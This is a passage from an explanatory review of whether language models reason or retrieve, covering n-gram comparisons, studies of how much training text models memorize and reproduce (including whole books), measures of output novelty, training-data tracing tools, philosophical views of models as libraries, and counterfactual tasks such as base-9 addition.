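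The features could be much more abstract. In *Parrot Mind*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023) divide the text of a worked solution into a template, which stays nearly the same across problems of one type, and content, which changes. In an old Chinese puzzle, the solver has to work out how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage from the total number of heads and legs. The template is the steps for setting up and solving two equations, and the content is the numbers. A model that has learned the template only has to copy the right numbers into the right places. Templates can also contain other templates, so a fairly small number of them can cover a very large number of problems. Yang and colleagues conclude that a parrot could reason if it learned this structure, though they admit that much language, such as casual conversation, lacks it.

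If retrieval includes filling in a template, it is no longer the opposite of generalization. Someone who works out 4,812 × 977 on paper retrieves a template for long multiplication and fills in the digits. The claim that models only retrieve is informative when its defenders specify which similarities between a new problem and the training data count. Experiments can test the claim if those similarities are shared words or word order, but if any shared structure counts, the claim is equally true of a good mathematician.

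Some of Kambhampati's statements are specific enough to test. *Position* says that if a model is retrieving, the complexity of a reasoning task should not affect its performance. By that standard, o1's drop from 97.8 to 23.6 percent on longer Blocks World problems counts against retrieval. But long problems are probably also rarer in the training text, so the drop could come from unfamiliarity. A cleaner test would use new problems with no close match in the training text, under a similarity measure fixed in advance. If accuracy held up as the wording changed and the problems grew longer, that would be a clearer refutation of retrieval.

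Other statements cannot be refuted. In 2024 Kambhampati wrote that if a model improved at planning after further training on planning problems, the training would only have turned planning into retrieval. Taken strictly, this discounts any success, because everything a model can do comes from training. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* has a similar problem. It assumes that a transformer maps a limited stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, and it treats reasoning-like output as statistical regularity. The assumption is true of any such predictor, whatever happens inside it.

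### Comparing models with real tables

An n-gram model is the version of the claim with the similarities spelled out: two contexts count as alike if they end in the same few words. Take a corpus of three sentences: "The dog chased the cat. The cat chased the mouse. The mouse ate the cheese." A model that looks at one previous word needs only this table:

| Last word | What came next, with counts |
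|---|---|
| the | cat 2, mouse 2, dog 1, cheese 1 |
| dog | chased 1 |
| cat | chased 1, end of sentence 1 |
| mouse | ate 1, end of sentence 1 |
| chased | the 2 |
| ate | the 1 |
| cheese | end of sentence 1 |

"The" has six recorded successors, two of them "cat", so P(cat | the) = 2/6. The model can already write sentences that aren't in its corpus, such as "The dog chased the mouse" and "The mouse ate the cat". If the model uses the previous two words instead of one, it can't write the second sentence, because only "cheese" follows "ate the" in the corpus, but it also copies more of its corpus.

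Suppose the prompt is "The dog chased the cat, so the animal that ran away was the". When the model uses one word of context, "cat" and "mouse" tie. When it uses two, the table has no entry for "was the". A common remedy, called backoff, is to drop the earliest word and try again, but here that brings back the tie. Contexts long enough to include the information that matters are usually missing from the table.

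Kambhampati remarks that the model behind the original ChatGPT is roughly a 3,001-gram model, since it predicts each token from about 3,000 before it. This describes the format of the model's input and output, but the model can't work by looking up counts in a table, because nearly every prompt of that length is new and the table would have no entry for it. An account of the model therefore has to explain how it predicts well on new prompts.

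More text fills some of the gaps. In *Infini-gram* (2024), Liu and colleagues built an n-gram model from a trillion tokens with no upper limit on n, so it can use the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus. Combining it with existing neural models improved their predictions, so those models had not already learned everything in the n-gram table.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how closely a transformer's predictions match rules of this kind. Nguyen trained a small model with 160 million weights on children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each of his 378 rules uses up to seven previous tokens and either keeps each one, ignores it, or lets any token stand in its place. One rule might count what followed "the", any word, and then "dog", which pools "the tired dog" with "the brown dog". For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule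 whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. On new stories, the rule and the transformer agreed on the most likely token up to 79 percent of the time. With a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68 percent.

Those percentages can easily mislead, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer. He stresses that the rules describe its predictions without explaining them. A working predictor would have to know in advance which of the 378 rules to apply. A single backoff rule, which needs no such choice, agreed with the transformer only 56.7 percent of the time. Averages over tokens also hide what matters in reasoning, because most words in a proof are easy to predict and the argument may depend on the few that aren't. Nguyen considers it intuitively clear that state-of-the-art models go well beyond n-gram rules.

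As his transformer trained, its predictions also came closer at first to the simplest rules, which use a few words of context, then drifted away from them while continuing to approach rules that use six or seven. More recent comparisons have found similar results. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews many studies in which neural models' predictions correlate with n-gram probabilities, especially early in training. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the Pythia models, a family trained in several sizes for research, with counts of five-word sequences. The correlation was 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

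Human readers may resemble tables of word sequences more than the best models do. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) found that the neural models most correlated with n-gram probabilities best predicted how long people's eyes rest on words, and that better language models sometimes predicted this less well. A table of word sequences describes models less well as they grow, though even the largest Pythia model in the comparison is tiny by current standards. This evidence doesn't rule out retrieval by subtler similarities.

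Researchers have also built a model that really does retrieve by subtler similarities. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a trained language model and let it consult its training text while predicting. Their system, kNN-LM, finds the stored passages whose internal representations in the network are nearest to that of the prompt, notes which words came next, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

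P(next word) = λ · P(from neighbors) + (1 − λ) · P(from model),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the neighbors. This lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, by 2.9 points to 15.79, with no further training. It helped most with rare patterns such as facts.

The improvement suggests that explicit retrieval does something an ordinary model doesn't, because a model that already retrieved freely from its training text should have gained little from searching that text again. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) weakens that inference. It recovered 55 percent of the improvement without retrieval, by combining two internal representations of the prompt. It also found that an approximate search for neighbors generalized better than an exact one.

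## How much of their training text do language models store?

Researchers estimate how much of its training text a model stores by getting it to reproduce passages and by measuring how much information its weights can hold.

### What counts as stored

The loosest measure counts a passage as stored if any prompt makes the model write it. This overcounts because, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues point out in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a model told to repeat "cat" a thousand times will do so whether or not that string was in its corpus. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) examines a procedure that recovers training text at a high rate. It finds that capable models reproduce comparable text from outside the corpus at essentially the same rate, because they are copying words already in the prompt.

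A stricter test is to give the model only the opening of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if the corpus contains some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model produces s when it is given p and always picks the most probable next token. For example, if the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

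A correct completion can still come from general prediction. Any competent model continues "1, 2, 3, 4" correctly, and a model that can do arithmetic can write out the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored them. Morris and colleagues therefore subtract what a model could have predicted anyway. If a model gives a passage x the probability P(x), a compression program that uses the model's predictions can store x in about −log₂ P(x) bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of text:

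bits memorized about x = max(0, log₂ P(x | trained model) − log₂ P(x | reference model)).

Suppose the reference model gives a 50-token passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ (4 bits per token) and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁰. The trained model has then memorized about 190 bits of information about the passage. If both models give it 2⁻¹⁰, the trained model has memorized nothing by this measure, although both would probably complete the passage correctly.

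The result depends on the reference model. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that its reference model also reproduced many functions almost exactly. The code may have been predictable boilerplate, or the reference model may have memorized near-identical code from its own corpus. If it was memorized, the subtraction undercounts how much the tested model stored.

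### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which come in four sizes from 125 million to 6 billion weights. Their corpus, The Pile, is public, so the researchers could take passages from it and check whether each model wrote the next 50 tokens exactly. They found three regularities:

- Larger models completed more passages. A tenfold increase in size raised the share by 19 percentage points.
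- Models completed a passage more often the more times it occurred in the corpus, and rarely completed one that occurred only a few times.
- Longer openings helped. The largest model completed 33 percent of passages after 50 tokens and 65 percent after 450.

These percentages are much higher than the extractable share of the whole corpus, because the sample deliberately included many repeated passages. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that at least 1 percent of The Pile was extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2 XL, which was trained on a different corpus. The GPT-2 models also provided a baseline for how many passages a model could complete through general prediction. On the sample with many repeats, GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent,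 so most of its completions came from stored text.

How much a model memorizes also depends on its training corpus. In another family of models, removing duplicate strings before training made a difference for passages repeated fewer than 35 times, reducing the share the models completed from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlapped with The Pile, and the one with 66 billion weights memorized a smaller fraction of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether careful curation or the different mix of text was responsible.

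Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the text that language models memorize into three groups. They used a complete list of the passages memorized by the Pythia models, which have from 70 million to 12 billion weights. A passage counted as memorized if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. A model *recites* text that occurs at least six times in the corpus, such as software licenses and Bible verses. It *reconstructs* text that follows a simple repeating or counting pattern, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". It *recollects* the rest, which is neither common nor obviously predictable.

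Recited text made up most of the memorized passages at every model size. Recollected text grew fastest, from 4.49 percent of memorized passages in the smallest model to 11.34 percent in the largest, so larger models are better at memorizing rare passages. The smallest model was already almost as good at reconstruction as the largest. Reconstruction isn't storage, because a model that has learned the pattern can complete a passage that was never in its corpus. The sorting rules detect only two kinds of pattern, and much of the code classified as recollected follows other templates, so the true share of recollected text in the largest model is probably lower than 11.34 percent.

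*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the memorization in a Pythia model with a billion weights happens early in training. It also questions whether an exact match over 32 tokens is a robust test. Under that rule, a stored passage fails if a single comma differs.

### Whole books

Averages over a corpus can hide works that a model has stored in full. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3. Books3 is a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers moved through each book in small steps and calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would write exactly the next 50.

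They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because the probability of the whole passage is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each token. A model that gives every correct token a 90 percent chance writes all 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on four books published after the Llama models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

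On average, Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, had memorized about 0.6 percent of the passages in Books3. Yet it had memorized practically all of Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given the first few words of the 304-page Harry Potter book, it wrote out a nearly exact copy, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. It had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data. The table gives the share of each book that lies in passages a model would write with at least the stated probability. All three models were trained on both books.

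| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had stored little of most of the 200 books, so a book's presence in the corpus doesn't mean that the model has stored it. Models probably store more of popular books because people quote and copy them all over the internet, which agrees with what Carlini and colleagues found about repetition. These amounts are lower bounds, since longer openings recover more text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token openings to nearly 80 percent with 800-token ones.

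Commercial models can store nearly whole books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models available in 2025 and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from the model's best single run, and settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they store. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0 percent doesn't measure how much of the book is in its weights. For the eleven copyrighted books in the study, most experiments recovered 10 percent or less.

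*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that three commercial models from different companies tended to reproduce the same books to similar degrees, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between any two models. That points to shared training data as the main cause. About 90 percent of the recovered passages longer than 150 words did not appear in two collections of web text totaling over 8 trillion tokens, but 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or LibGen, both pirate libraries. So the companies probably trained on complete copies of the books, not only on excerpts from websites.

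### How much could fit in the weights?

No one can test every passage in a corpus of trillions of tokens, but researchers can estimate the most a model could store. Morris and colleagues did this by training models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

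The researchers trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on larger and larger sets of strings. Each model memorized everything at first, but eventually adding more strings didn't increase the total amount it memorized. A model with 6.86 million weights memorized at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the models didn't use most of the extra precision for storage.

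Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits = 28.8 × 10⁹ bits = 3.6 gigabytes.

A token of English text is about four characters, and a character takes one byte, so the corpus as plain text would need

15 × 10¹² × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes,

or almost 17,000 times as much. That comparison is unfair to the model, because plain text wastes space. A good compressor needs only about 4 bits per token, which brings the corpus down to 7.5 terabytes. (Morris and colleagues give its size as around 7 terabytes, close to this compressed figure.) The compressed corpus is still about 2,100 times larger than what the model could hold.

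This calculation assumes that the capacity figure holds for a model 400 times larger than any used to measure it. Estimates of that figure also vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.0 for small sets of weights added to an existing model, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 using random labels. But the conclusion hardly depends on which figure is right. A 16-bit weight can't hold more than 16 bits of information, and even at that unreachable limit the model would hold 16 gigabytes, or about 0.2 percent of the compressed corpus.

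Two other assumptions affect the result more. The first is that every token is new text. A license that occurs a million times needs storing only once, so a model may be able to reproduce a larger share of its corpus than calculated. The second is the model's size. A model with a trillion weights could hold 450 gigabytes, or 6 percent of the same compressed corpus, if it used its capacity for nothing else. Holding all of it would take about 17 trillion weights.

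By the same arithmetic, a model can easily store some books whole. At 4 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 50 kilobytes, and a model with 70 billion weights would have room for about 630,000 such novels. A published test question with its answer takes far less space than a novel, which is one reason to be careful with test scores.

Models keep learning after they fill this space. When Morris and colleagues trained models on deduplicated web text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With larger corpora, they memorized less about each passage and predicted unseen text better. One explanation is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to store what they have in common. With enough text, the models completed passages from their corpus no more often than passages they had never seen. These results don't conflict with those on famous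 books, because this experiment used short web passages without repeats.

Exact lookup therefore explains some of a model's outputs but not the model as a whole. A model that recites the opening chapters of Harry Potter is reproducing stored text, but it can't do that with most of its corpus because it has no exact copy of most of it. This storage limit doesn't rule out approximate retrieval, since a copy can be arbitrarily small if it loses enough detail. But 3.6 gigabytes spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens is about one bit per 500-token page, so most of what the model keeps from an ordinary page must be what that page shares with many others.

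### Do the weights contain copies?

In copyright cases, both sides have overstated their position. Cooper and colleagues note that authors who sue tend to call models giant copy machines, while the companies say that models contain only statistical correlations. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court largely ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, it held that the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained reproductions of the lyrics, even if the lyrics were stored as probability values. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that GEMA didn't have to show where in the model the lyrics were, because it was enough that simple requests produced recognizable lyrics. OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reports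 its objection that models store no copies that anyone could simply call up. That is a fair description for most text, but not for Harry Potter in Llama 3.1 70B.

The High Court in London took a different view of an image model in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in November 2025. The Munich court ruled against the music company Suno in July 2026, and The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes that decision as directly contradicting the London one. The rulings concern different kinds of model under different laws, so they can't settle how much any language model stores. In the Suno case, the Munich court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, much as Chiang had compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG. For language models, the comparison fits a book that a model can reproduce almost whole much better than it fits an average page of the training text.

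## How much of what language models write is new?

Extraction experiments show what a model can reproduce when someone tries to make it copy. Researchers measure how often models copy in ordinary use by letting a model write freely and then searching its training corpus for each sequence of tokens in the output.

### Counting new sequences

The usual measure is n-gram novelty, the share of n-token sequences in an output that never occur in the training corpus:

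novelty at n = (n-grams in the output that are not in the corpus) / (all n-grams in the output).

The corpus used earlier was "The dog chased the cat. The cat chased the mouse. The mouse ate the cheese." Suppose a model writes "The cat chased the mouse and the mouse ate the cheese." If each word is a token, the sentence has 11 tokens and therefore ten pairs. Only "mouse and" and "and the" are missing from the corpus, so novelty at n = 2 is 2/10, or 20 percent. The sentence also has seven sequences of five words. Only two of them, "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse ate the cheese", are in the corpus, so novelty at n = 5 is 5/7, or 71 percent, even though the model's sentence is just two copied sentences joined by "and".

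The share of sequences that are new rises with their length, n, for any writer, because a sequence that contains a new one is itself new. People often reuse common word pairs but rarely repeat ten words in a row by accident. A figure of 71 percent is therefore hard to interpret without a human score, so researchers compare models with new human text of the same kind.

### Two studies that disagree

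*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) tested three small networks trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, which was trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued 1,000 openings from held-out documents, and the study compared the share of new sequences in its continuations with the share in the human ones. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) made the same kind of count for the Pythia models, trained on The Pile, which has 334 billion tokens. The table shows the results for the Wikipedia models and the largest Pythia model.

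| Study | Length of sequence | Models | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | 2 words | 2–3% | 6% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 3 words | 17–22% | 31% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

In the 2021 study, models repeated more short sequences than people did, but fewer sequences longer than about six words. In the 2024 study, models repeated fewer short sequences than people did and more long ones. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpus may explain the difference, but their results point to two other causes.

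One is how the models sampled their text. The 2021 models chose each word from the 40 most likely candidates, while Pythia could pick any token, and unlikely tokens make new pairs. When Merrill and colleagues restricted Pythia to likelier tokens, its text became less novel than the human text at short lengths as well as long ones. Under one such setting, novelty at n = 10 fell from 93 to 71 percent.

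The result also depends on the choice of human text. McCoy and colleagues used held-out documents from the same collections as the training text. Merrill and colleagues started with the same approach, but found that a quarter of The Pile's held-out documents shared a 50-token sequence with the training text, far too many for coincidence. Compared with those documents, Pythia's text looked more novel than human text at every sequence length. When they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after The Pile was complete, Pythia's text looked less novel than human text for long sequences. The held-out documents McCoy and colleagues used in 2021 may also have overlapped with the training text.

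Both studies found some very long copies. GPT-2 occasionally reproduced passages of over 1,000 words, and Pythia reproduced software licenses and standard blocks of code. Larger Pythia models also copied more. For each token, Merrill and colleagues measured the length of the longest stretch ending there that also occurs in the corpus. This length averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model and 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for text written by people.

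### Creativity and quality

A different way of counting gives much lower scores to text made of copied pieces. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, calculate the share of words that lie outside every matching sequence of at least L words. When L = 5, only "and" lies outside in the sentence about the cat and the mouse, so the score is 1/11, or 9 percent, compared with 71 percent for n-gram novelty. Their "creativity index" adds up these shares over a range of values of L.

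Lu and colleagues compared text from five models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat, with published novels, popular modern poems and famous speeches. The index was 52 percent higher for the human novels than for the models' text, 31 percent higher for the poems and 115 percent higher for the speeches. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5 percent. They compare models to DJs, who remix existing tracks, and skilled authors to composers.

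The researchers acknowledge that they compared the models with unusually good writers. The index also varies a lot between people. *The Hunger Games* scored 35 percent higher than *Twilight*, but that gap isn't evidence that *Twilight* was retrieved from stored text. A lower score shows that a text uses more familiar phrases, and very different ways of writing can produce such a text.

Lu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning from human ratings lowered the index by 30 percent on average. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that post-training made a model's text more original. Both studies included OLMo, a model family with a public training corpus, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the conflict. Padmakumar and colleagues think the results may differ because they searched the model's own training corpus, while the earlier study searched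 a general collection of web pages. The two studies also counted matches differently and set different writing tasks. The newer result comes from a single pair of models, so the effect of post-training on novelty remains unclear.

Their main contribution is to combine originality with quality. If o is the share of unseen n-grams and q is a quality score between 0 and 1, then

novelty = 2oq / (o + q).

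Entirely new gibberish (o = 1, q = 0) scores 0, and so does a perfect poem copied word for word. GPT-4o graded the quality, and its grades correlated moderately with people's. Base models usually scored below the human reference answers. The post-trained OLMo model with 7 billion weights scored higher than the references at writing single lines of poetry, because 70.5 percent of its five-token sequences were new, compared with 35.8 percent of theirs, and the quality was almost the same. The human figure is so low that many of the reference lines may already have been in the corpus. On problems that required an inventive use of household objects, the same model scored well below the references, mostly because its solutions were lower in quality.

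Professional writers' judgments show that rarity alone doesn't make a word sequence creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 writers mark expressions in passages from *The New Yorker* and from OLMo models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense and fitted its context. The most novel quarter of expressions failed that standard in about 91 percent of ratings. One expression that failed was GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A quarter of the creative expressions were less novel than average. In the OLMo models' text, but not in the human text, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context. So some of what the earlier studies count as new is probably error.

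A follow-up study found that the odds of producing a creative expression were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human writers. It used only five passages from each model, and both models date from 2025. Novelty can be counted exactly only when the training corpus is public, so exact counts exist only for models much weaker than the best ones.

### Tracing an answer to the corpus

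Averages don't show where a particular answer came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that takes an OLMo model's answer and finds its verbatim matches in the model's full training data (4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model) in about 4.5 seconds. The tool alphabetically sorts every suffix of the corpus (the text from a given point to the end) in advance, so it can find a sequence without reading the whole corpus. It then highlights the matches with the least common words.

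In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One line of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in its post-training data. The model could have learned the line there, but the match doesn't explain how it came to use it for this problem. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the output.

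The highlights can also exaggerate copying. According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the corpus. With the three-sentence corpus, "the dog chased the" and "chased the mouse" would merge into "the dog chased the mouse", which isn't in the corpus.

Exact matching can also miss copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) examined code with renamed variables and functions. Renaming breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many files, and OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first. A model that copies a program and renames its variables will therefore look more original than it is.

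*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by an OLMo model with 32 billion weights and found little verbatim overlap. Of the copied tokens, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 percent in its decision. This is weak evidence that the decisions were original, because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it.

### What random splicing can't do

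New sequences rule out the claim that a model only returns passages stored from its corpus, but they don't rule out recombination. A program that draws words at random from the three-sentence corpus might print "cheese the ate dog the", which is 100 percent novel at n = 2 and n = 5, a higher score than any human author gets. So Bender can point out that "stochastic" already allows for new text. Evidence against random splicing has to involve something a splicing program would rarely get right.

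McCoy and colleagues found that 74 percent of the sentences from one of their models trained on Wikipedia had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had, compared with 76 percent for human text. But joining two copied sentences with "and" can also create a new structure, so it matters more whether the new structure follows the rules of the language. GPT-2 invented the plural "FOIA-requesters" for people who request government records. After a clause containing the singular nouns "agency", "reason" and "information", it correctly used the plural verb "are". A program that looked only at the last few words would have been more likely to write "is". GPT-2's invented words were well formed 96 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for new words in human text.

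The researchers may have picked the FOIA sentence because it was impressive. A controlled experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, which Millière and Buckner describe, avoids this problem. Models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs are adjacent still produced the right verb form when many words separated the two. Rearranging fragments of that text according to which words usually appear next to each other would not produce this result. The models must be using some rule or abstraction about subjects and verbs, though a defender of approximate retrieval could call it a very general template.

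New content that is also correct is harder to produce by chance than content that is only new. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and at each step ten continuations read equally well but only one is right. A program choosing at random would get the whole solution right about once in ten billion attempts. GPT-2 often wrote new content that was incorrect. In one new and grammatical sequence, it gave the weight of a device as 1,240 pounds and then as 735 kilograms, although 1,240 pounds is about 562 kilograms.

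A model that regularly produces correct new content is therefore not splicing at random. It may still be adapting a worked example from its training data, and to judge whether it is, we need to know how close the nearest example was. Proofs of open problems are the most informative case because nobody had published an answer to adapt.

### Libraries, librarians and new names

Some philosophers and psychologists think language models would still belong in the same category as printing presses even if the text they wrote was new and correct. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a cultural technology, a means of passing on what people already know. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops a version of this view called bibliotechnism, which holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so whatever they write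 has meaning only because people meant something by the text the models were trained on.

A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare because the biographer wrote about him, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. The meaning of a new sentence is harder to explain because it can't be inherited from an original. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that picks single words at random from a corpus. If it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would have a meaning but the sentence would not, just as a sentence shape blown into sand by the wind has no meaning.

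They then imagine a program that takes a human sentence and swaps in another name. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but new and meaningful. Its words get their meanings from the corpus, and its form comes from the human sentence. They argue that modern models can also write new, meaningful sentences, because their output depends on whether their training text is intelligible, so a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. On this account, a library-like system can write meaningful new text, and a language model differs from the random program in what it preserves from its sources.

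New names are a problem for the account. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for the person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no text in the corpus uses it for him. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and discusses them. The parts didn't exist before the model drew them, so no earlier author can have referred to them. Lederman and Mahowald cite related abilities in support but don't report running this task.

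A defender of the library view can look for human intentions elsewhere:

- **The raters.** People who rate a model's answers might give its words their meaning. But base models, which nobody has trained on ratings, also write apparently meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could introduce names too.
- **The developers.** A thermometer can report a temperature nobody has thought of, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model to chat and another built an identical one to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chat model's words had meaning.
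- **The user.** Whoever wrote the prompt may have intended the new name to refer to the person described. But a random program could produce the same prompt by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that words can get their meaning from what a reader could come to know through them. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, but object that a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably predicted rain would then be speaking English.

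The reply about users seems stronger than Lederman and Mahowald allow. In their actual experiment, a person asked for a name and intended it to stand for somebody. Their objection depends on a case without such a person, in which the prompt is randomly generated. A reader who agrees that wind-blown sand means nothing may say the same about the answer to such a prompt. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a related view, that most model text has inherited meaning but the new names don't refer to anything. The drawback is that a passage that seems perfectly clear would then be partly meaningless.

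The solution they explore at most length is that models have beliefs and intentions in an undemanding sense. Under a view called interpretationism, a system has these states if and only if attributing them explains its behavior well, which requires predictions that are accurate, cover many situations and are easy to derive. Saying that an apple wants to fall doesn't meet this standard, because gravity predicts much more. Saying that a model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre may meet it, because the intention predicts which facts the model will give next, and nobody can easily work those out from the weights. The view doesn't require consciousness or high intelligence. Many philosophers reject it, and for them the new names remain a puzzle about meaning.

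The picture task matters to the question of retrieval whichever theory of meaning is right. If a model names the parts of a picture it has just drawn and keeps using each name for the same part, it can't have looked up in its corpus which name belongs to which part. It could still have learned from the corpus how people introduce a name and go on using it, and applied that pattern to the new picture.

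## What happens when a familiar task is changed?

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one assumption changed, so that the usual answer is wrong but the same method still works. A model that recalls its answers should perform differently on such a task from a model that works them out.

### Adding in base 9

To add 27 and 35 in base 10, we start with 7 and 5, which make twelve. That is one ten and two left over, so the last digit is 2, with 1 to carry. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 62. In base 9, the digits stop at 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. Twelve is now one nine and three left over, so the last digit is 3, again with 1 to carry. The first digit is still 6, and the answer is 63.

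Someone who understands carrying only has to change the size at which a column overflows. Someone who has merely memorized that 27 + 35 is 62 will get it wrong. (Not every sum works as a test. 12 + 34 is 46 in both bases, because nothing overflows.)

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven tests on this idea. They write a task as a function, y = f_w(x), where x is the input, y is the correct output and w is the set of assumptions behind the task, such as the number base. Evaluators normally choose new inputs x and keep w fixed, but Wu and colleagues changed w. They chose assumptions that were less common than the usual ones, though people may have written about them before.

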